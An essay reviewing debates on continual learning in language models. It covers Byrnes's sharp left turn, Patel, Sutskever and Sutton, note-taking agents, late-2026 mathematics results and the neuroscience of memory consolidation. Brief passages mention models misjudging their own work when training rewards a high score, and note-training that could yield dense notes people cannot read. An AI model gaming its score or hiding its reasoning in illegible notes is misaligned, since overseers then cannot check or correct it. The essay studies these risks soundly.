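The three ingredients also explain where Byrnes puts the sharp left turn. Soares described it as the point where an AI's abilities begin to generalize far beyond its training. Byrnes, in reply to a comment on his review, defines it as the transition from having no open-ended autonomous learning to having it. On this definition, a model could improve greatly through more computing power and better data without ever making the turn, if people still supplied the selection and accumulation. A system that could do all three by itself would keep finding new ideas and options, and so would keep moving further from the conditions in which its developers tested it.

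The dispute over weights therefore matters for safety. If only changed weights can accumulate understanding, the turn requires a developer to build a system that updates them. If notes are enough, the turn could happen to a model the developer has already released.

### Patel's complaint about learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build LLM tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks and was bothered that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and correcting themselves, but he had no way to give a model feedback that would produce the same improvement.

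Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends the child away after the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker straight away. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for another. Patel thinks no student would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became.

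The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad, but they became good after he had rewritten a paragraph or two. The model lost this sense of his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, summarised long sessions to preserve such knowledge, but Patel found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

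His evidence is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025. Newer models would start from a higher level, but that does not answer his complaint that models don't improve with practice. The saxophone is harder to teach through written instructions than bookkeeping or most other office work, though, because so much of playing an instrument is physical control that nobody can write down.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks the gap between people and models is one of degree. His best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then updating, in something like a reinforcement-learning step. Developers could train a model the same way, using comments from colleagues and the model's own checks on its work. He says models do this worse than people because they judge their own work less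 reliably, especially when training pushes them to get a good score, and because they learn less from each example. Both abilities were improving. The first reason is Pope's condition again, and it suggests that unfreezing the weights would not help much until models could judge their own work more reliably.

Greenblatt also argues that learning on the job was often not the main obstacle. In software engineering, models in 2025 did worse than people who had only three hours, too little time to learn much on the job. The models were less capable or got confused. He accepts that Patel's podcast tasks may be different.

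### Sutskever and Sutton

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a different diagnosis in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever — We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and attributed this to how they learn in the first place. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so.

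He thought evolution may explain the human advantage in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He concluded that people may simply have a better way of learning. He suggested that part of it is a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going long before the final result. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that she is driving badly, and after about ten hours she is good enough. This internal sense is close to what Byrnes calls discernment.

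Sutskever's diagnosis supports an objection that one commenter made to Byrnes. If a model gained real understanding by updating its weights, a frozen copy would still have that understanding. So frozen weights can hold deep understanding, and if current models lack it, the fault may be in how they learned. In that case, continuing the same kind of training after release would add more shallow knowledge. Byrnes could accept the point about the copy, since his argument is about how a system reaches new understanding, but he would then need to show that ordinary training reaches it.

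Sutskever thinks learning after release matters. He said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. He imagines a superintelligence like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would involve a period of trial and error.

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, takes this view furthest. In *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025), he told Patel that LLMs learn what people would say, have no real expectations about what will happen, and do not change when events differ from what they seemed to predict. Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and start again, but Sutton was not persuaded. His position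 is much stronger as a claim about lasting change than as a general claim that models make no adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement that Brown and colleagues measured as GPT-3 was given more examples.

Sutton's best argument is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training set could have included them. Sutton says that in a system built for continual learning, such knowledge "just goes into the weights". This is a good reason for a system to keep learning, but it doesn't show that the weights are the only place to store what it learns, since a file could hold some of it, such as clients' preferences.

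Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discussed this point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview about their new company, Oak Lab. Sutton said that creating an LLM involves generating and organising many new concepts, all through changes to the weights, and he sees no sense in letting that happen only once. Javed agreed that context has a role, since it changes the state from which a model makes its next prediction, but said that a system must also be able to update its weights. He gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. The brain replaces something that had been true for decades, which is a much deeper change than adding a fact.

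Both men have a commercial interest in this view, because Oak Lab aims to build agents that never stop learning. Javed said that the lab's methods would have to start with a new model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it gains knowledge. Patel had asked Sutton why researchers could not begin with an LLM and teach it from experience. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that in practice researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who use more general methods. Patel disagreed in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

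### Whether the change would come suddenly

Patel's June essay gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected models to become much more valuable once that happened, because copies of one model could do different jobs and combine what they learned. Such a model might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its design. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, replied that he gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research before then, which would bring forward advances such as continual learning.

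In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel compared the development of continual learning to that of in-context learning. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning was powerful, but developers were still improving it years later. He expected some company to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, competitors to copy and improve it, and human-level ability to take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore did not expect whichever company made the breakthrough first to dominate the market.

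Patel also cited the companies' own spending as evidence. They were paying for training exercises to teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this would make little sense if models were about to learn on the job, since people don't need to rehearse every piece of software before they start work. He accepted that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately, but thought this didn't apply to the many skills that belong to one workplace. For example, a biologist he met had to judge whether dots on her slides were really macrophages, a type of immune cell. When an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that, Patel replied that nobody could afford a separate training project for each small task in each laboratory.

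Greenblatt gives another reason to expect gradual change. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a model learned as much per operation as the best people do, that much training would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He thinks early versions will probably learn less from each example than people do, or need much more computing to learn as much. He expects developers to make up for this with far more data and practice, and to automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people.

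## The view that context and written notes can do the work of consolidation

Amodei expects AI to transform the economy whether or not anyone solves continual learning. In August 2025, according to Transformer, he said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". He gave his reasons early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, after Patel asked how soon a model could learn video editing the way his own editors had.

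Amodei replied that a model could gather at the start most of what an editor learns over months. It would use a computer as an employee does, look through old interviews and the edit history, read viewers' posts, ask the staff questions, and then edit the video. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles. His hunch, at about even odds, was that within one to three years a model would match an editor with six months' experience.

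### Broad training and a longer context window

Amodei relies on two things developers already do. One is training on a wide range of material. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned mostly from fan fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet, and could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a rough estimate of the next price, though it had never seen that list. He says Anthropic likewise builds practice tasks so that skills will generalize, not to cover every skill. This is his answer to Patel's point that companies wouldn't pay for such exercises if models could learn at work.

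The other is in-context learning, which he describes as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. He thinks these two methods may be enough for his "country of geniuses", and he is confident they are enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He also sees a good chance that Anthropic or a competitor will solve continual learning within a year or two. One idea he mentions is simply to make the context window longer.

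Patel objected that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed at roughly that size, and that users found models got worse as a long context filled up. Amodei called this an engineering problem. To serve a long context, a company has to keep the network's intermediate results for the whole text in its chips' memory, which is expensive. Quality may drop when a developer trains a model on short texts and then sells it with a long window. Patel pointed out that training on longer texts would leave room for fewer of them on the same budget, and they did not discuss the point further.

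Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel replied that code is unusual because it serves as a written memory of the whole project. Amodei took this as support for his view that reading can replace months of learning. Both are right, but context can replace experience only if someone has written that experience down, and much of what an editor knows about a host's taste may never have been written down.

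### What a model writes down and when it reads it back

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, describes how a model could create the missing record itself. It assumes that nobody finds a good way to update the weights of one copy of a model during use. A day's work provides very little training data, and attempts to train on it usually cause forgetting or change almost nothing.

Under the proposal, a model collects perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text in its context while carrying out a task. Before the session closes, it writes short notes that every later session should have, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". These notes, which the post calls memories, go into the context window at the start of each session. The model also writes detailed, potentially long documentation of what it did and learned. The documentation stays on disk, and the model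 searches it when a task seems to need it.

Several products already work roughly like this. Claude Code loads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. The post's author keeps this file short and uses it to point to longer documents. Skills hold procedures in folders of written instructions and sometimes small programs. The agent starts with only each skill's name and a brief description, and opens the rest if the task appears to match. An accounting firm could write a skill for closing the month's books, which would take up almost no context until the end of the month. ChatGPT and Claude also save memories about their users between conversations. Transformer describes Claude's as a separate database that the model consults much as it would an attached file.

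A document on disk helps only if the model looks for it, and the model will not open a skill whose description is misleading.

One reader of the post mentioned recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window. The model writes small programs to search the text and passes pieces of it to other copies of itself. The reader reported that this gave much better results on long texts, even some that would have fitted in the window. With GPT-5 the typical cost was similar, but each run took several times as long.

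*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that note-taking doesn't yet work very well, and gives a plausible reason. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned in the session from what a fresh copy would already have in its weights. It also has to predict how that copy will respond to the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant things. The author found that Kimi K2.5 treated whatever was at the start of its context as important and kept mentioning it in unrelated conversations.

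### Training a model to take better notes

The post proposes to improve this with reinforcement learning. A model finishes a practice task and writes its memories and documentation. Fresh copies then attempt further tasks with those notes, and the training rewards the whole sequence. In simplified form:

reward = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ − λ × (length of the memories)

S₁ is the score on the original task, and the other scores come from the copies that used the notes. The constant λ sets the penalty for long memories, which would otherwise fill the window. The author guesses that about 89% of the later tasks should resemble the first, 10% should be quite different and 1% should be identical. The different tasks teach a model to ignore notes that don't apply. Scoring many runs in a row would also reward it for correcting old notes and removing useless ones.

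The author had not tried any of this when the post appeared. One risk the author mentions is that the training would favour very dense notes that people find hard to read. Notes have a large advantage over weights because people can inspect them, and dense notes would weaken that advantage.

This training would also change the weights, but only before release. It would make the model better at taking notes in general, and the weights would then stay frozen for every customer. Under the proposal, gains in intelligence also come from new releases. Each new version takes over the old one's notes, rewrites them more compactly and continues from there. A firm would not have to retrain anything or let its private data into the weights, and the developer could keep serving all its customers from one set of weights.

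The author argues that if releases came every day or every hour, the arrangement would be the same in practice as continual learning. That seems right, but the weights would then be changing almost constantly. The disagreement with Byrnes would be about how often they need to change and whether each customer needs a separate set.

### A working year in tokens

If an office worker reads and hears 30,000 words a day, that is 40,000 tokens at about four tokens for every three words. A year of 250 working days comes to 10 million tokens, so a window of one million tokens holds the worker's last 25 working days in full.

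The model also needs space for its current task. If that task takes half of the window, 500,000 tokens remain for the past. The table shows how much of each day fits in that space as the worker's experience grows.

| Working days | Tokens taken in | Tokens kept per day | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 million | 20,000 | 1/2 |
| 125 (six months) | 5 million | 4,000 | 1/10 |
| 250 (one year) | 10 million | 2,000 | 1/20 |
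| 2,500 (ten years) | 100 million | 200 | 1/200 |

After one year, the model can keep about 1,500 words on each day, enough for a detailed diary entry. After ten years, it can keep about 150. These amounts would grow in proportion to the context window, and a ten-million-token window would hold a full record of one year if the task needed little room.

An AI agent can use up text much faster than this worker. *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes an agent that does ten tasks a day, using 500,000 tokens on each and saving 1,000 tokens of memories from it. The agent processes five million tokens a day, 125 times as many as the worker, and saves only one token for every 500 it processes. It writes 10,000 tokens of memories a day, which fill the spare half of its window in 50 days. The author made up these numbers to show how much room there is, and considers 1,000 tokens per task very high. If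 the agent wrote 1,000 tokens a day instead, the space would last 500 days.

The token counts leave out what a worker picks up from tone of voice, faces and handling things. They also overstate how much the worker retains, because people keep only a small part of the 30,000 words they take in each day, and they compress it too.

The two kinds of compression may preserve different things. A written summary keeps facts, rules, stated preferences and file locations well. It tends to lose the reasons for a decision, as Patel found when Claude Code undid improvements he had made with it. It also loses details whose importance could not have been foreseen. An agent doing the accounts might record that a supplier sends its invoices late, but not which months they were late. If the delays turned out a year later to follow a pattern, the note would not show it. The full documentation might still contain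 the dates, but the model might not search it.

### Whether notes amount to understanding

The post explains human consolidation as a way around a small working memory. People can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so to do anything complicated they have to build up knowledge in long-term memory, which they can recall without effort. A model can keep a million tokens available. The author estimates that it reads around 100,000 words a second, compared with perhaps ten for a person, and concludes that a model reading its notes is more like a person remembering than a person reading.

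Several readers disagreed. One observed that people who depend on written notes often don't memorize them, and that experts differ from beginners because their knowledge has become part of how they think. The same reader had also found that models attend to a long context less reliably than the author's comparison suggests.

Another reader gave the example of chess, where a model can learn the rules from its context but cannot become a world-class player by reading about as many games as a human champion has studied. The same would apply to becoming fluent in a new theory while a project is still developing it. The reader thought in-context learning might produce this level of skill in principle, but saw no sign that current models were on the way to it. Until they are, a model with notes mostly uses the skills it already had to look things up.

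The author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples. The author predicted that if Claude wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy with those notes would play better, and the process could repeat. The prediction is reasonable, and someone could test it by having a model keep notes over hundreds of games and comparing it with a copy that has none. But the reader's standard was the best human players. Steady improvement that stopped at the level of a decent amateur would be useful at work but would still support the reader's objection.

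### New mathematics from models with fixed weights

Nobody has directly tested Byrnes's doubt that frozen models could extend an unfamiliar field, but by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence, mostly from mathematics, on whether models can solve open problems in existing fields.

The most carefully controlled test uses problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of the more than 600 that were still open, based on interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof assistant Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

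Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved three more problems, and 172 attempts on the others failed. All the attempts cost over $220,000. The scores probably understate what the models can do in ordinary mathematical writing. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

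This test comes fairly close to the situation Amodei and the post describe. The weights stayed fixed during each attempt. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the agent could save notes, delegate work to other agents and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The models had finished training before anyone published a solution, so they could not have memorised one. Astra's two successes in the main test took 15 and 16 hours of work. Byrnes accepted that frozen models might match what human geniuses could do in a minute, and that estimate now looks too low for mathematics.

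His main claim is harder to test this way. Erdős problems belong to fields that the training data covers well, and each attempt started from nothing, so the test could not show whether notes from one problem would help with the next. Results varied a good deal between attempts at the same problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

OpenAI's own release, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. By Epoch AI's count, at least one person or AI system had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by October 29, many of them in this release. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about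 three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If each group answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of them.

Mathematicians had checked only part of this by the end of November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and counts 14 further manuscripts that OpenAI revised. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

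Lean confirms that a proof follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question people were asking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is probably a valid solution anyway.

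The newest claims are larger and less certain. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also claimed to have a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but did not publish it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers have verified the proof, but it takes this from another newspaper, so the claim needs better confirmation.

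The same article quotes two mathematicians whose comments bear on whether such results show understanding. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it uses structures that people built. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. A model can evidently produce a useful proof without giving people a new way to think about the subject, and a correct proof doesn't establish whether the model has one itself.

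It is also unclear how much of this work came from frozen weights. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would mean the weights were fixed while the model solved each problem. Sutherland advises treating the statement as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The model was also still in development, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". OpenAI has not made clear whether anything the model learned from one problem changed its weights before it tried another.

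Training between releases causes a similar difficulty. In Epoch AI's main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same tools, budget and ability to take notes. Sol solved no problems and Astra solved two, so the gain came from whatever OpenAI changed in training Astra. The results are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can find new mathematics in a single session. To show that notes can replace consolidation, researchers would have to keep one released model for several months, let it build up notes on a series of new problems, and compare it with the same model working without notes.

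## How much adult brains still change, and when what they learn generalizes

Byrnes and Patel compare models with adults who learn through lasting changes in their brains, and both expect this learning to carry over to new problems. Neuroscientists have good evidence that adult brains keep changing, but many of the changes are slow, much of the brain's organisation settles in childhood, and much adult learning carries over only to similar tasks.

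### A fast store and a slow store

Damage to the hippocampus usually destroys recent memories and spares old ones. In severe cases the lost period covers 15 years or more. Animals show the same pattern over days or weeks. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a place where they had received electric shocks. Rats that lost the hippocampus to surgery within a day showed no sign of remembering, while rats that had the surgery later were still afraid. A memory that only faded would have been weaker after the longer wait, so something outside the hippocampus must have strengthened in the meantime.

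McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this by the division of labour between a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. The hippocampus keeps a compressed sketch of an experience, and each replay, during rest, sleep or deliberate recall, changes the neocortex a little more. In their simplest model, H is the strength of the memory in the hippocampus and K its strength in the neocortex, and at each step

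change in H = −D × H

change in K = C × H − d × K

D and d are rates of forgetting, and C is the rate at which replay builds up the neocortical memory. Surgery removes H and leaves only K, which is near zero on the first day and larger some weeks later.

The model raises the question of why the brain doesn't write straight into the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues answered it with an artificial neural network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learned simple facts about living things. Given the input "robin can", for example, it had to produce "grow", "move" and "fly". After each fact, the program adjusted every weight w by

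Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

where E is the error on that fact and ε is a small number, here 0.1. The program kept mixing facts about different species. Adjustments that suited all birds added up, and adjustments that conflicted cancelled out. After 500 passes through the facts, the network represented oaks much like pines and robins much like canaries, although nobody had given it those groupings. If it then learned that a sparrow is a bird, it could also say what sparrows can do, because its representation of a sparrow had come to resemble those of the other birds.

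The researchers next taught the network that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on these facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and even plants to some extent, as flightless swimmers. When they mixed the penguin facts in with everything else, it learned more slowly, but its earlier knowledge was almost undamaged. On this theory, the hippocampus holds the new fact while replay gradually mixes it into the knowledge already stored in the neocortex. Engineers have copied this idea in several methods for training networks.

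People forget much less abruptly than such networks. In a standard experiment, volunteers learn word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners. Afterward, they still recall more than half of the first list. A network trained the same way lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single pair from the second right. Something similar can happen in brains. McClelland and colleagues cite then-unpublished work by Michael Merzenich, who found that highly repetitive hand movements could blur the brain's map of the hand and cause a loss of coordination, and that varied practice could correct this.

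In 1995 the evidence for replay came mostly from rats. Recordings of 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons showed that cells that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it slept beforehand. Researchers then had little direct evidence that the replay reached the neocortex, but in 2007 Ji and Wilson reported matching replay in the rat's visual cortex. In 2009 Rudoy and colleagues gave evidence that replay helps memory in people. Volunteers learned where 50 pictures belonged on a screen, each with its own sound, and then took a nap. They remembered the positions better for pictures whose sounds the experimenters quietly played during the nap.

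The neocortex can also learn faster than the original theory implied. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats for weeks on where to find different flavours of food in an arena. The rats could then learn where to find new flavours in a single trial, and kept those memories even when the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. Similarly, someone who knows one accounting program usually learns another much faster than a beginner would.

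### Why a brain might leave some memories unconsolidated

Some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently, which the 1995 theory did not explain. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as doing so improves its predictions about new situations.

Their model has three parts. A "teacher" network stands for the environment and produces examples by the rule

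y = w · x + noise

where x lists the features of an experience, w holds fixed weights, and y is an outcome that follows partly from x. A "notebook", which stands for the hippocampus, stores each example after one exposure. A "student", which stands for the neocortex, learns by gradually adjusting its own weights as the notebook replays the examples. Sun and colleagues measured two kinds of error:

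memory error = average of (y − student's prediction)² over past experiences

generalization error = the same average over all the experiences that the teacher could produce in future

When the teacher produced no noise, more replay reduced both errors. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay at first improved generalization and then made it worse, because the student began to overfit, learning the noise in particular examples. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, any replay did harm. The best system therefore stops replay early for unpredictable experiences and leaves their details in the notebook.

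The paper's example is a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that fresh strawberries taste sweet and that birds may catch fish, but not that her father's shirt matches the strawberries, though her hippocampus may retain that detail for the rest of her life. Arbitrary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, can still be worth consolidating if they are reliable.

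The theory can also account for conflicting results on amnesia. If only predictable experiences consolidate, damage to the hippocampus should spare old memories of predictable experiences but destroy memories of unpredictable ones, whatever their age. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of a real experience, so their match with past experiments depends on assumptions that may be wrong. They also expect the brain to judge predictability imperfectly. For example, people may consolidate false information because they hear it often.

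If the theory is right, a good learner would put only some of what it learns into its weights. A bookkeeper's neocortex should absorb how a firm handles refunds, while the odd reason for one late payment is better kept as a separate memory or in a file. However, the notebook alone generalized worst in the simulations, because a new situation is rarely close to any stored one. An LLM uses notes more flexibly, since it can reason about what it retrieves. So the result favours having a slow learner as well as a store of details, but doesn't show how far reasoning over notes could make up for lacking a slow learner.

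### London taxi drivers

To get a licence, a London taxi driver has to learn roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks, which usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 male trainees and 31 men who were not training, then tested them again three to four years later. Of the 59 trainees who returned, 39 had qualified and 20 had failed or given up.

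At the start, the groups did not differ measurably in IQ, memory or brain structure. The table shows how they compared at the end.

| | Qualified | Did not qualify | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study per week | 35 hours | 17 hours | None |
| Rear part of the hippocampus | Grew | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Judging distances between London landmarks | Better than controls | Better than controls | – |
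| Redrawing a complex figure from memory after 30 minutes | Worse than controls | No clear difference from controls | – |

This is strong evidence that adult learning can change the brain enough to show up on a scan. The men were in their thirties and forties on average, and each served as his own comparison. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since the trainees decided how hard to study, and those who qualified may have had brains that changed more easily. A scan also cannot show whether the growth came from new connections, new neurons or supporting cells. The men who failed had learned London better than the controls without any visible change in the brain, so adults can learn without a change that a scan detects.

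Years of training improved taxi drivers' general skill at learning routes but weakened some other kinds of memory. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, licensed drivers learned an unfamiliar town better than other people did, but they had more trouble with a new district that they had to fit into their existing mental map of London. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* found that drivers remembered fewer new word pairs than controls.

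Training meant to improve general abilities often carries over less. In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 87 publications on working-memory training. The training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some form of training. The person Patel describes, who gets better at a whole job, may therefore need to practise that job and get feedback on the results that matter.

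In *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, Pisupati and Niv suggest that people learn new things while protecting the old by sorting experience into contexts and keeping separate settings for each. Suppose a shop moves the biscuits while builders work on the usual aisle. A shopper who stores the change as temporary can go back to the old route when the builders leave, but one who overwrites the old route has to learn it again.

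People can sort their experience too finely or too coarsely. If they sort it too finely, they may keep an outdated fear intact in a context of its own, which Pisupati and Niv think may contribute to some forms of anxiety. If they sort it too coarsely, they may generalize too widely, so that a bad experience affects how they respond to situations that have little to do with it, as happens in post-traumatic stress disorder.

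### Sleep, motor skill and insight

If replay during sleep builds lasting knowledge, people should do better after a night's sleep than after the same number of hours awake. In *Practice with sleep makes perfect* (2002), Matthew Walker and colleagues taught people to type a short sequence of keys as fast as they could. After a night's sleep, they were 20% faster and just as accurate. Others who spent the same amount of time awake improved by 2%, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002).

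Later work found this effect to be much smaller. Rickard, Cai and colleagues, in *Sleep Does Not Enhance Motor Sequence Learning*, pointed out that the usual methods could produce an apparent gain even if sleep did nothing. People tend to slow down during long blocks of typing and recover after a break, so a test the next day compares their rested speed with their tired speed. Sheth, Janvelyan and Khan (2008), in *Practice Makes Imperfect*, found overnight gains only in people whose progress had stalled or reversed during long practice, and concluded that sleep restored their performance.

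Rickard and Pan (2017), in *Time for Considering the Possibility That Sleep Plays No Unique Role*, describe a meta-analysis that pooled 88 results from earlier studies. After adjusting for tiredness and other confounding factors, they found no improvement after sleep. People who slept still did slightly better than people who stayed awake, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Among closely matched groups, the difference was 0.44, but only one kind of study produced it consistently. In those studies, the two groups also took their tests at different times of day, which affects performance.

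Schmid, Erlacher and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep-dependent motor memory consolidation in healthy adults*, pooled 48 studies and found almost the same effect size, 0.43, but interpreted it as support for a general benefit of sleep. If that is right, the average sleeper would outperform about two-thirds of the people who stayed awake, compared with half if sleep had no effect. *Comparison of online, offline, and hybrid hypotheses of motor sequence learning* disputes this, reporting that journals have published positive results too readily and that, after also correcting for this, people seem to forget a little over several hours whether or not they sleep. The studies support at most a modest benefit, perhaps only protection against forgetting.

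The evidence that sleep matters is clearer for memory in general. The Rastle Lab, a psychology group, combined five decades of studies and found that missing a night's sleep before learning, and so learning while tired, impaired memory by 0.62 standard deviations. Missing a night's sleep after learning, which disrupts consolidation, impaired it by 0.28. The group warns that small studies and selective publication may have inflated both estimates.

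Insight is closer to what Byrnes means by understanding, because it involves finding a pattern that nobody pointed out. In *Sleep inspires insight*, Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004) gave volunteers strings of digits to reduce to a single answer using two rules. The volunteers weren't told that the second step always gave the final answer. After some practice, they spent eight hours either asleep or awake, with one waking group by day and another by night. Afterwards, 59% of the sleepers found the shortcut, against 23% of each waking group. Sleep did not help people who had not practised first, which suggests that it acted on what the others had already learned.

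Later evidence fits less well with slow consolidation. Lacaux and colleagues used the same kind of task in 2021 and let people doze in a chair. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with about 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who went on into deeper sleep. The groups were small, but deeper sleep did not help in this study, even though researchers have linked replay mostly to deep sleep. In *Sleep does not influence schema-facilitated motor memory consolidation*, Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues (2023) also found that sleep did not especially help people fit new movements into a pattern they already knew. Karpathy was right that language models have nothing like nightly consolidation, but it remains uncertain how much of people's ability to generalize comes from it.

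### What adult brains find hard to change

Some parts of the brain are most open to experience during critical periods early in life. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes during its first few months left most cells in its visual cortex responding only to the other eye. The same procedure had little effect on adult cats. Language learning follows a looser version of this pattern. In 2018, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker estimated from an online grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people that the ability to learn grammar stays strong until about age 17 and then declines. Adults can learn a new language well, but few come to sound like native speakers.

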